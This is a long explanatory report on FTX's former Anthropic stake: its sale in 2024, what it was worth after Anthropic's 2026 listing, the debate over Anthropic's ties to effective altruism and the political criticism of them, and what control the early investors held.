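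This argument is much less persuasive once an estate can pay every petition-date claim in full, because the surplus can go to customers whose coins have risen without reducing the repayment of those who held dollars. For the customers with coins, being "repaid in full" meant missing a large rise in prices while FTX's administrators held their property. This is also why the ownership argument continued after the February compromise. BeInCrypto reported a new dispute over the second Anthropic sale, in which creditors again argued that the shares should benefit FTX's customers.

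They also objected to how the estate sold other assets. It had sold SOL at a steep discount, partly because the coins were locked and could not be resold immediately. One creditor complained of a discount of almost 75% and sarcastically thanked the lawyers for "bleeding the estate one hour at a time". The Anthropic sales look much better, since the price was at or near the company's latest valuation.

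Another grievance was that the plan Dorsey approved in October 2024 could give FTX's shareholders part of $1 billion in assets that the government had seized. Shareholders would normally be paid last and get nothing.

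## What the sold shares were worth after Anthropic's 2026 listing

The Anthropic shares that the FTX estate sold in 2024 had no stock exchange price until the company listed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic (2026) then set the final price at $83. The first trade, on 19 November, was at $111.50, but the shares lost most of their gain over the $83 price within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, also puts the close at just over $97, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

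### From 44.5 million shares to 445 million

These prices can't be compared directly with the $30 a share that the estate received, because Anthropic split its stock in between. Each share became ten on 17 September 2026, according to a newswire item, 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) ("Anthropic carried out a 10-for-1 split of its Class A and Class N shares on 17 September").

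That item mentions only Anthropic's two main classes of ordinary shares, while FTX had bought preferred stock. Preferred stock generally converts into ordinary shares when a company lists, and its terms normally adjust for a split, so a holder who would have received one ordinary share gets ten. The published valuations suggest this happened. In May 2026 investors paid $589.01 a share at a valuation of $965 billion, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. In November, $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), which implies about 18.1 billion. Ten times the May figure is 16.4 billion, and Anthropic sold nearly a billion more shares in the listing. Shares for staff could account for much of the rest.

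The FTX stake of 44,539,240 shares therefore became 445,392,400. At $97.17 each, they were worth $43.28 billion, about 32 times the $1.336 billion that the estate received and 87 times what Alameda had paid. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), which summarises a calculation by the cryptocurrency site Decrypt, gives the same value for the stake.

The buyers had to accept non-voting shares, but this does not affect the calculation. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares have the same financial rights as the Class A shares that trade on the Nasdaq, and they generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

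The first-day close is a convenient price for valuing the shares, but the price moved sharply over the next two weeks. The shares fell as low as $73.85 in the following week, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within minutes of the market opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) ("Anthropic's share price hits a record, then quickly falls").

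| Date or event | Price per share after the split | Value of the former FTX stake |
|---|---|---|
| Estate's sales, 2024 | $3.00 | $1.3 billion |
| Funding round, May 2026 | $58.90 | $26.2 billion |
| Bottom of the listing range | $70.00 | $31.2 billion |
| Top of the listing range | $78.00 | $34.7 billion |
| Final listing price | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $49.7 billion |
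| First-day close | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |
| Low of the following week | $73.85 | $32.9 billion |
| Close on 30 November | $106.45 | $47.4 billion |
| High on 4 December | $124.17 | $55.3 billion |

The estate could not have collected any of these amounts on the day. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the listing, equal to about 5% of the FTX stake. If the estate had kept its shares, it would almost certainly still have held most of them at the end of 19 November. Selling 445 million shares afterwards, nearly half as many as Anthropic and its shareholders had just sold, would probably have pushed the price down.

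### Why some published figures are too high

In October 2026, a month before the listing, EconoTimes published *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026), whose $117.6 billion figure is more than three times too high. It is 7.84% of a $1.5 trillion valuation, but 7.84% was FTX's stake in early 2024, before Anthropic issued many more shares. Adjusted for the split, the company had about 5.7 billion shares in January 2024 and 18.1 billion at its listing. By then the same block was about 2.5% of the company, worth $37 billion at the $83 share price that corresponds to a $1.5 trillion valuation.

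EconoTimes said that its calculation held the percentage constant and ignored later dilution, but its estimates for other investors seem to allow for it. The venture firm Spark Capital invested $75 million in 2023 at a valuation of about $5 billion, which would have bought 1.5% of Anthropic. The article estimates Spark's holding at $10.9 billion, or about 0.7% of $1.5 trillion. If Spark's percentage fell by half, FTX's would have fallen too.

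The same mistake explains another published figure, $75 billion, which is roughly 7.84% of the $965 billion valuation from May 2026. At the $589.01 per share that investors paid, 44.5 million shares come to $26.2 billion.

People were making this mistake before the estate sold any shares. In January 2024 the law professors Ayres and Donohue (2024) argued that FTX had never really been bankrupt, and wrote that Anthropic's new $18.4 billion valuation would add roughly $2.5 billion to the estate. That is 13.56% of $18.4 billion, so they appear to have used FTX's original stake. The 7.84% that FTX still held would have been worth about $1.4 billion at that valuation, close to what the estate received.

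Multiplying the number of shares by the share price avoids the problem, because dilution does not change how many shares a holder has. It also avoids relying on valuations, which can differ even when reporters agree on the price. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives the same $97 close as the other reports, but its $1.3 trillion valuation is less than Anthropic was worth at $83 a share.

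### What the buyers gained

Every buyer who kept the shares had the same proportional gain, since all of them paid about $30 a share. The table shows what some of the 2024 purchases would have been worth at the first-day close if the buyers still held all their shares, which is not known for most of them.

| Buyer | Paid in 2024 | Value at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC (Mubadala, Abu Dhabi) | $500 million | $16.2 billion |
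| G Squared | $135 million | $4.4 billion |
| Jane Street | $100 million | $3.2 billion |
| Fidelity funds | $45 million | $1.5 billion |
| Craig Falls | $20 million | $648 million |
| Ford Foundation | $5 million | $162 million |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | $1 million | $32 million |

ATIC did extraordinarily well. Its shares were worth about as much as everything the estate had expected, in May 2024, to distribute to creditors.

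Jane Street paid $100 million for its Anthropic shares in March 2024, according to the sale contract and EconoTimes. Grigera Naón writes in *Fortune* that the firm spent $1.34 billion, but that was the total from all the buyers in both sales. Grigera Naón also writes that Jane Street's stake would probably be worth "over $35 million" after the listing. This must be a slip for $35 billion, which is roughly the value of the whole former FTX stake at the top of the price range. Jane Street's total gain on Anthropic may be larger than the table shows, because the firm also invested in the company's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, according to Anthropic (2025).

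Hussain Sajwani, the founder of the Dubai property group DAMAC, said his chief investment officer called him at 11:30 one night in 2024, with only a couple of hours left to bid for FTX's Anthropic shares. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that DAMAC paid $50 million for about 1.67 million shares, and that Sajwani now values his stake at around $3 billion.

Those shares became 16.7 million after the split and were worth about $1.6 billion at the first-day close. They would be worth $3 billion at a price of $180, but the price had not gone above $124.17 by 4 December. Sajwani may not have meant the FTX shares alone. He told CNBC that he had added to his position in every funding round since, and he did not disclose DAMAC's total investment. The $3 billion could therefore be an honest estimate of his entire Anthropic stake, which headline writers then attributed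 to the first $50 million.

*Forbes* gives a lower estimate, valuing his whole holding at $1.9 billion and attributing nearly three quarters of it, or about $1.4 billion, to the FTX purchase. That fits the share count well, because the price fell 9% the day after the listing. He made about 30 times his money on the FTX shares, not 60.

### Did the estate sell too early?

Bankman-Fried thinks the administrators gave up a fortune by selling the shares. Grigera Naón reports that he expressed his frustration about the sale to the *New York Times* just before the listing. In hindsight, he is right that the shares were worth keeping, but the administrators had to decide in early 2024, and their decision should be judged on what they could have known then.

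Critics make the same complaint about other assets. In 2023 the estate sold its stake in Anysphere, a maker of AI coding tools, for $200,000, the same amount FTX had paid. SpaceX reportedly bought the company later at a valuation of $60 billion. MEXC's *FTX Sold SpaceX, Anthropic and Robinhood Stakes Too Early* cites Mysten Labs, a blockchain developer, as another example. The estate got less than $100 million for an investment that would have been worth about $1.2 billion in early 2025.

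Such lists depend on the date chosen for the comparison. The estate sold tens of millions of SOL for about $64 each in 2024. Creditors were furious, and they seemed to have been right when SOL reached $293.31 in January 2025. But on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's first day of trading, SOL was at $68.50, so an estate that had kept its SOL would have gained only about 7% in two and a half years. Holding the Anthropic shares would have been far more profitable, but nobody had a reliable way of knowing that in advance.

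Still, the FTX estate had a decent case for waiting to sell. Investors were excited about AI, Amazon and Google had committed billions of dollars to Anthropic, and the shares had nearly tripled in value since Alameda bought them. The estate also did not urgently need money, since it had $6.4 billion in cash and expected to repay customers in full.

However, Anthropic's reported valuation had fallen from more than $18 billion to $15 billion by the time the judge approved the sale, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*. The estate could reasonably have feared that demand had peaked. Even Ayres and Donohue, who thought the estate's assets were undervalued, used the $18.4 billion valuation and did not suggest that the shares were worth many times more.

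The buyers' behaviour is better evidence that the shares' later growth was not predictable. Jane Street, Fidelity and Mubadala are sophisticated investors, and any of them could have offered $40 a share to get a larger part of the block. At the first-day close, the shares had nearly quadrupled in value every year since the March 2024 sale. If the buyers could have predicted that growth, they would have competed to pay far more than $30.

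#### The estate owed fixed sums

The administrators' main defence is that they had to turn property into cash for people with fixed claims, rather than run an investment fund. Those people had more to lose from a fall in the shares than to gain from a rise.

For example, an estate owes its creditors $100 and has $95 in cash plus shares worth $10. If it sells the shares, it can pay everyone and has $5 left towards interest. If it keeps them and they become worthless, the creditors are $5 short. If the shares rise to $320, the creditors still get their $100 and some interest, but most of the profit goes to somebody else. The creditors should therefore want the estate to sell.

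This was a strong argument in early 2024, because the judge had ruled in January that claims would keep their petition-date values. It justified selling enough shares to make repayment safe, but it doesn't explain why the estate had to sell all of them by the end of May, when it already expected to repay customers in full from its other assets.

#### One company was a concentrated risk

The second defence is that the value of a single private company can collapse. Anthropic was losing money and had larger rivals, and its shares were hard to sell. A seller who waits may also be forced to sell at a bad moment. In the summer of 2026, the investment fund Situational Awareness had to accept a 20% discount on its Anthropic stake in a sale with a 12-hour deadline, even though investors wanted the shares far more than they had in 2024 (Dina 2026, *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at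 a 20% discount*). The FTX estate had accepted a discount of at most about 7%.

The risk looks smaller relative to the whole estate, because the Anthropic sales supplied only 8 or 9% of what the estate expected to distribute. If it had kept all the shares and Anthropic had then failed completely, creditors would still have received about 108% of the petition-date value of their claims, instead of the planned 118%.

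The estate could also have kept some of the shares. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* quotes its request for permission to sell "all or portions of Anthropic Shares at different times", but the estate sold the whole block in about ten weeks. Keeping a tenth would have reduced the 2024 proceeds by $134 million, less than 1% of the expected distribution. That tenth was worth $4.3 billion at the first-day close. The estate could evidently hold some investments for longer, because according to MEXC it kept its position in funds run by the investment firm K5 that own shares in SpaceX.

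Selling most of the shares was therefore sensible given what was known in early 2024. Keeping a small part would also have been sensible, and it is fair to criticise the administrators for not doing so. But almost nobody, including their critics, had good reason in 2024 to expect a 32-fold rise.

To capture most of the gain, the estate would have had to keep its shares until about four years after the bankruptcy. In September 2025 Anthropic was worth $183 billion. Even with no dilution since early 2024, FTX's stake would have been worth only about $14 billion then, a third of its value at the first-day close. Most of the rise came in the following 14 months.

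### Who would have received the gain?

If the estate had kept the whole block, it would have had nearly $42 billion more on paper at the first-day close, more than twice the roughly $18 billion it recovered from all its assets, including the Anthropic shares. Under the bankruptcy's rules, customers would probably not have received most of this money, though much of the anger about the sale assumes that they would have.

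A customer with 100 SOL on the exchange had a claim of $1,600, based on the petition-date price of $16. John Ray, who ran the estate, has said its recoveries allowed repayments of 118 to 143% of such claims, so the customer could expect at most about $2,290. In November 2026 the coins would have cost $6,850. A profit on Anthropic shares would not by itself have closed that gap, because the claim's size did not depend on what the estate owned. A richer estate might have paid interest for longer or at a higher rate, but interest on $1,600 would have used little of a $42 billion gain.

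Government claims ranked behind those of customers and other ordinary creditors. Ray said in early 2024 that FTX faced $9 billion in government claims, according to Blockworks. Anything left after all creditors had been paid would normally have gone to the owners of the bankrupt companies. An Alameda subsidiary had held the Anthropic shares, and Bankman-Fried owned most of Alameda, so he would have been among the main beneficiaries of waiting to sell, at least until the government tried to collect the $11.02 billion he had been ordered to forfeit. The government can use forfeited money to compensate victims, so customers might have received some of the profit that way.

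Such a large surplus might have led to a change in the rules. The judge did not approve the repayment plan until October 2024, and customers would have fought much harder over a plan that sent tens of billions of dollars to FTX's owners without paying customers the current value of their coins. Customers could also have revived their claim to own the shares, and they would have received the whole gain if they had won. They would probably have done better if the estate had kept the shares, but how much better would have depended on a negotiation or a lawsuit.

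## How Anthropic describes its ties to effective altruism, and what critics say

The FTX estate had sold its last Anthropic shares by June 2024, but people kept asking how closely the company was tied to effective altruism, the movement Bankman-Fried had made notorious. Anthropic's leaders have avoided the label. Some members of the movement find this evasive, because many people at the company have a history with it. Opponents of AI regulation go further and treat Anthropic as the movement's political project.

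### What Anthropic's leaders have said

In 2023, the year after FTX collapsed, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* visited Anthropic and wrote a mostly favourable profile. He saw staff wearing clothing from effective altruism conferences, heard them use the movement's jargon, and found more social and professional ties to its organisations than he could easily track. Roose mentioned sceptics who thought AI companies were stoking fear out of self-interest or as indirect advertising. Dario Amodei repeated the company's argument that safety research needs powerful models, and added that if everyone with a conscience refused to build them, the work would be left to people who had none.

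When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in March 2025, she said she was not the expert on it, didn't "identify with that terminology", and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists there but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Later in 2025, Dario Amodei recalled in an interview with Big Technology that he had had doubts about Bankman-Fried.

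Daniela Amodei later gave *TIME* a different answer. She compared the relationship to sharing parts of a political ideology without having a political affiliation. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, anormative, called this "a notable change" and took her to mean that Anthropic's leaders shared the movement's principles but did not belong to its community. Another member thought Anthropic could not keep giving the *Wired* answer because so many people had laughed at it. *TIME* wrote that the company had deep roots in effective altruism, and that the label had attracted criticism after Bankman-Fried's fraud.

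The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock market listing, mentions neither effective altruism nor FTX. It says the company's unusual structure reflects a commitment to "safety and responsibility", and describes the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main points from the whole filing, none of them about effective altruism or FTX. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". A company trying to sound normal would have little reason to bring up effective altruism or FTX, which had sold its entire stake in Anthropic more than two years before.

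The founders' plans for their money still sound a lot like effective altruism, though rich people gave away fortunes long before the movement existed. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If that means 5% of the whole company, the pledged shares were worth almost $88 billion at the end of the first day's trading. Neither pledge commits the money to the movement's causes.

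### The personal ties

burner2 (2025), a pseudonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum, gathered many of the ties in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. The table lists the main ones, with a few from press reports. It includes GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income, usually 10%, to effective charities.

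| Person | Role at Anthropic | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge; former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Daniela Amodei | President | Married to Holden Karnofsky |
| Holden Karnofsky | Technical staff since January 2025 | Co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy |
| Amanda Askell | Early employee | 67th person to sign the pledge; formerly married to William MacAskill, a founder of the movement |
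| Luke Muehlhauser | Board member in 2023 | Senior program officer at Open Philanthropy |
| Zach Robinson | Trustee in 2025 | Chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trustee in 2025 | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Trustee in 2025 | Runs Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported |

Some of these ties are weaker than others. Bahl worked in global health before effective altruism existed, and the head of a charity can accept a GiveWell grant without believing in the movement. Amodei and Askell made their pledges more than a decade ago, and at least one other early signatory has since disowned the movement.

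Karnofsky's connection is much closer. He and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and he and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario, her brother, while they were engaged, Mathews and Goldman report. Anthropic did not announce that it had hired Karnofsky. He updated his LinkedIn profile, and the company confirmed the appointment when *Fortune* asked. He had previously persuaded one of the world's largest effective altruist funders to take AI risk seriously. At Anthropic, he reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and helps write the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of increasingly powerful models.

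It is hard to call effective altruism peripheral to a company that gave Holden Karnofsky this job. Still, Anthropic could reasonably have hired him for his expertise, since he had worked on AI risk for about a decade and had sat on OpenAI's board. His marriage to Anthropic's president would raise questions at any company, whatever his philosophy.

### The complaint from within the movement

The title of burner2's post borrows the phrase "consistently candid" from OpenAI's board, which said Sam Altman had not been so when it dismissed him in 2023. burner2 accepts that the Amodeis may not think of themselves as effective altruists and does not ask Anthropic to adopt the name, but suggests the company could say that many of its people are motivated by the movement's principles. burner2 argues that Daniela Amodei and Askell instead left the impression that there was hardly any connection.

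burner2 argues that leaders who are evasive about Anthropic's links to effective altruism, which anyone can look up online, may be less honest when the stakes are higher and nobody can catch them. Anthropic asks the public to believe what it says about matters that outsiders can't easily check, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing.

Other forum members thought the evasiveness was unfair to the movement, because Anthropic had drawn money and staff from it. They argued that if those who benefit never say so, others will see less reason to fund or join the movement.

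Defenders argued that "I don't identify with that terminology" describes how Daniela Amodei sees herself, that she is the best judge of that, and that signing a charity pledge years ago does not commit anyone to a movement for life. One defender added that *Wired* had mentioned the early investors' links to effective altruism just before quoting her, so readers were unlikely to be deceived. burner2 answered that the journalist had supplied this information, so it did not show that Anthropic was being open.

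An Anthropic employee took a position somewhere between the two. The employee identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too, and called Anthropic "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though much less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee thought the quotations were "pretty misleading" in isolation, but sympathised with anyone whose old remarks a journalist might search for signs of hypocrisy.

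Another commenter distinguished between a company that happens to be full of Mormons and one that calls itself a Mormon company. Anthropic can truthfully deny being an effective altruist company in the second sense, but it would be false to suggest that few effective altruists work there.

Most of the remarks in *Wired* are defensible individually. The exception is "outdated", because the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was then a trustee of the body that can choose members of Anthropic's board. Together, the remarks would have misled a reader who knew nothing else about the company, and the same person gave *TIME* a more accurate answer. The critics are therefore right that the remarks gave a misleading impression, but this doesn't prove that anybody lied.

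#### What early investors thought they had been told

Critics within the movement make a more serious complaint about Anthropic's candour over its products. Dustin Moskovitz reportedly came away from conversations with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not pushing the frontier. It would build very capable models for its research but release one only after a competitor had released something as good, to avoid speeding up the competition. Nishad Singh, the FTX engineering chief and Series B investor, reportedly had the same impression. The independent researcher who writes as Gwern also had it after talking to Amodei in October 2022.

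Anthropic's first releases were consistent with that policy. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said was ahead of the competition, and it has often released leading models since. Some employees say that holding back was a strategic priority for a time but never a commitment.

The evidence is people's memories of private conversations, so it cannot establish whether Amodei made a promise, explained himself badly or later changed his mind. Still, three people with no obvious reason to coordinate describe much the same understanding, and two of them were investors. If they are right, Anthropic owed them an explanation when its policy changed. This is a much better reason for distrust than an awkward answer about a label, because someone might have invested based on that understanding.

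### The charge from political opponents

In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). Regulatory capture is when an industry or its largest companies get the government to make rules that serve their interests.

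Safety rules could help a large company if smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Suppose the rules cost every AI developer $20 million a year. Anthropic took in about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would take in that much in less than three hours. A start-up that had raised $20 million in total would have to close. The large company could therefore sincerely support the rules for safety reasons and still end up with fewer competitors.

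In November 2025 Sacks widened the accusation from Anthropic to the movement's donors. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes this as an alleged $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruist billionaires. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate advanced AI or halt its development. She traces much of their money to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Three of the four had also invested in Anthropic.

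Sacks made a partisan version of the charge on 1 March 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes his post, which said that the Biden administration's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic once Biden left office. He was complaining about Democrats rather than effective altruists, but his complaint was consistent with the charge that a small group of friends moves between government, charities and Anthropic.

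Conservative writers have also criticised effective altruism. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, attacks the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, calling it a product of a misanthropic and "ultra-utilitarian" movement. Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, describes the movement as the atheist religion of a global technology elite and says it now seeks influence over AI.

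The accusation that uses FTX most directly appeared on the conservative site HotAir in September 2026. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, argues that the organisations asking for AI safety rules are "a clan" of friends with shared beliefs and financial interests, and that their claimed independence is invented. He notes that Bankman-Fried gave heavily to Democrats and lobbied for regulation of his own industry, and he thinks Dario Amodei is making much the same arguments to much the same people. He also reproduces a post by a group called the Innovation Council, which quotes an accusation that Amodei is copying Bankman-Fried's "exact same tactics" to get a "regulatory monopoly".

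The critics have a serious argument as well as insults. Bankman-Fried told Washington that he wanted sensible rules for cryptocurrency while he was stealing from his customers, and many people believed him partly because he seemed so altruistic. Politicians who remember that have reason to be careful when another rich company asks for regulation on behalf of humanity. They would be right to check who funds the supposedly independent groups that agree with the company, and whether those donors own its shares. Some critics make the same point about the organisations that test Anthropic's models. Sincerity isn't much reassurance either, because a person who truly believes that extinction is at stake may feel justified in using almost any tactic.

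### The replies

Dario Amodei answered Sacks's attacks with a long public statement. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he said that Anthropic's models were not politically biased and that the company was committed to American leadership in AI and supported start-ups. The last point at least addresses the charge of regulatory capture, though any company accused of harming start-ups would say the same. Daniela Amodei said at a *Wired* event in December 2025 that she disagreed with the administration's view of regulation and expected the market to reward companies that made AI safe.

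Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that much of its work promoted scientific progress, and that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view that AI carried unprecedented risks as well as enormous benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, thought Sacks and Weiss-Blatt had mistaken a scattered collection of university labs, charities and blogs for a coordinated operation. He also argued that a danger is no less real because some wealthy people worry about it.

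Sacks's main evidence that the donors had manipulated the public was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The difference is striking, but the poll doesn't show what caused it, and the two countries also differ in their politics, news media and recent economic history. Adelstein noted that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors mainly talk about. If a billion dollars did go into frightening Americans about extinction, it did not work very well.

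Sacks also had interests at stake. He co-founded an investment firm, Craft Ventures, and has long argued for leaving AI companies largely unregulated. His criticism of Anthropic could still be right, as could Anthropic's views on AI despite its interest in regulation.

### Who invested, and what follows from it

Bankman-Fried's companies supplied most of the money from Anthropic's first two funding rounds, so "financial godfather" is a fair description of that period. It fits the company in 2026 less well. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, and FTX's $500 million was less than half of one percent of that.

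The "spiritual" half of the title is harder to defend. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 but met Bankman-Fried only around the time Amodei left OpenAI, at the end of 2020. Bankman-Fried could not have given him views he had already published. Karnofsky, who knew Amodei well and was making the case for AI safety in 2016, would be a much better candidate for godfather.

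Strom suggests that the people around FTX and those now promoting AI regulation are largely the same group. They do overlap socially and have taken money from some of the same people. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, not FTX, and having a fraudulent investor is not evidence of taking part in the fraud. The similarity in tactics is also weak evidence, because companies in new industries often ask for regulation, sometimes to shape it and sometimes because customers trust a regulated industry more.

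Another difficulty for the political charge is that effective altruists who criticise Anthropic accuse it of nearly the opposite. They say it tried to weaken strong safety laws, including California's proposed SB 1047, by opposing an independent agency and powers to act before harm occurred. They also object that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued against New York's RAISE Act by making what they consider a false claim that it might hurt small companies.

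If these critics are right, Anthropic has not been using fear to get the strictest rules it can. Someone who suspects regulatory capture could answer that the company would want rules strict enough to burden newcomers but loose enough not to burden itself. This is possible, but then Anthropic's support for regulation and its opposition to regulation both count as proof of regulatory capture. A fairer test would be whether each law it has supported requires small developers to comply. A company trying to drive out small companies would not naturally make Clark's argument about them, whether or not it was accurate.

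Orlowski's charge about Claude's constitution is easier to check, because Anthropic publishes the document. The 2023 version took some principles from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service, and a cult would be unlikely to use either source. The January 2026 version keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous situations, whereas a thorough utilitarian would let the model break any rule if the consequences looked good enough. Effective altruism's influence is still visible elsewhere. According to burner2, Anthropic's first stated value is to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which is very close to longtermism.

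Some criticism comes from people who do not oppose regulation. Scharpf (2026), the author of *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, is an economist who has spent two decades building social enterprises. She argues that effective altruism took its methods from development economists such as Esther Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee and Michael Kremer, who were testing anti-poverty programmes with controlled experiments years earlier. In her view, technology companies then used promises of future giving to excuse reckless behaviour now. She counts Anthropic among them because it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its listing documents while continuing to build the technology.

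Her charge is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on FTX or any conspiracy. A pledge to give away 80% of a fortune does nothing for people harmed in making it. But she exaggerates one detail when she says this warning takes up more than 90 pages of the filing. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, and criticised Anthropic for downplaying the danger.

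### What harm can be shown?

In its filing, Anthropic warns investors of a political backlash against its positions on safety, and the company has faced one. Damage traced specifically to FTX or effective altruism is much harder to find.

In 2026 the Department of War declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Booth notes in *Behind my first TIME cover* that the government had never before applied this designation to an American company. Drawing on interviews with defence officials and people familiar with both sides of the negotiations, he traces the decision to a contract dispute that had been building for months. Scharpf writes that the dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department had reportedly been using Claude to analyse intelligence until then, so Bankman-Fried's earlier investment had evidently not deterred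 it.

A June 2026 headline on Fortune's *david sacks* page attributes Anthropic's clashes with the government to "a decision not to play by the new rules of Trump's Washington". Sacks had left his White House post by then. His attacks may have made officials less willing to compromise with a company they had come to see as ideological. If so, the association with effective altruism harmed Anthropic, but this is a guess about the officials' motives, and the contract dispute is enough to explain what the department did.

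Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that Anthropic's reputation for caution was helping it win over large businesses, many of which preferred Claude to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz gives reasons unrelated to effective altruism: unpopular models, stronger competition from OpenAI, customers' concerns about data retention, and possibly the time of year.

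The association does not appear to have deterred investors either. Venture firms put large sums into Anthropic in May 2023, six months after FTX's bankruptcy, when the association was most embarrassing. On 16 September 2026 the conservative radio host Hugh Hewitt shared an article that he said had "killed Anthropic's credibility in ten minutes of reading". Nine weeks later the company sold shares to the public at $83, above the range it had proposed. Share prices reflect expected profits, though, and a company can be very profitable while voters and politicians distrust it.

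Some harm would go unrecorded, because nobody counts the researchers who never applied for a job or the officials who stopped returning calls. The label is also less well known than people inside the movement tend to assume. One commenter on burner2's post guessed that about 20% of people in technology had heard of effective altruism and that few of them gave it much thought. Another guessed that the figure was much higher among people working on AI in Silicon Valley. But Anthropic's listing fell on the same day that Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, so more people are likely to make the connection.

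Anthropic has most clearly lost trust among effective altruists themselves, because of how it talked about its ties to them. The commenter burner2 wrote of the *Wired* remarks: "makes me trust them less to act honestly in the future". Several other commenters agreed, including some who liked the company and would have been happy with a plain admission.

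## What control and influence the early money bought

In November 2022, as FTX was failing, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked who would control Anthropic if FTX were liquidated. FTX had supplied about $500 million of a $580 million round, so an outsider could easily have assumed that it owned most of the company. Other forum members doubted that it did, because a start-up rarely sells more than half of itself in one round. One guessed that the shares might carry no voting rights.

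The FTX group held 13.56% of Anthropic without votes or a board seat, and the people who bought the shares in 2024 had to accept the same terms. The bankruptcy gave several dozen new owners a claim on Anthropic's future profits, but control stayed with the holders of voting shares, who were mainly founders and staff.

### What the Series A investors could vote on

The 2021 investors got votes, but too few to decide ordinary matters. The charter also gave them a separate say over the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

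*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes provisions that gave shareholders two ways to change the Trust's powers. One required separate majorities among the founders, the Series A holders and the holders of other voting preferred stock. The other required 75% of all votes. Non-voting shares such as FTX's counted in neither. From November 2025, the first route required 75% of the founders' shares and 75% of the other voting preferred stock, while still requiring only a majority of the Series A. The second required 85% of all votes. Three quarters of the directors also had to agree.

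Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the other early investors could stop a group vote if the holders of most Series A shares refused. Stopping an overall vote was harder. It took more than 15% of the votes, and by May 2026 the Series A investors owned only about 3% of the company. Their veto gave them some power to protect the Trust but did not let them decide what Anthropic built or when it released it.

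The early investors still had no director of their own by 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board shortly before the listing. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the Trust elected four directors, and the holders of voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. She is not among the investors Anthropic named in its first two rounds.

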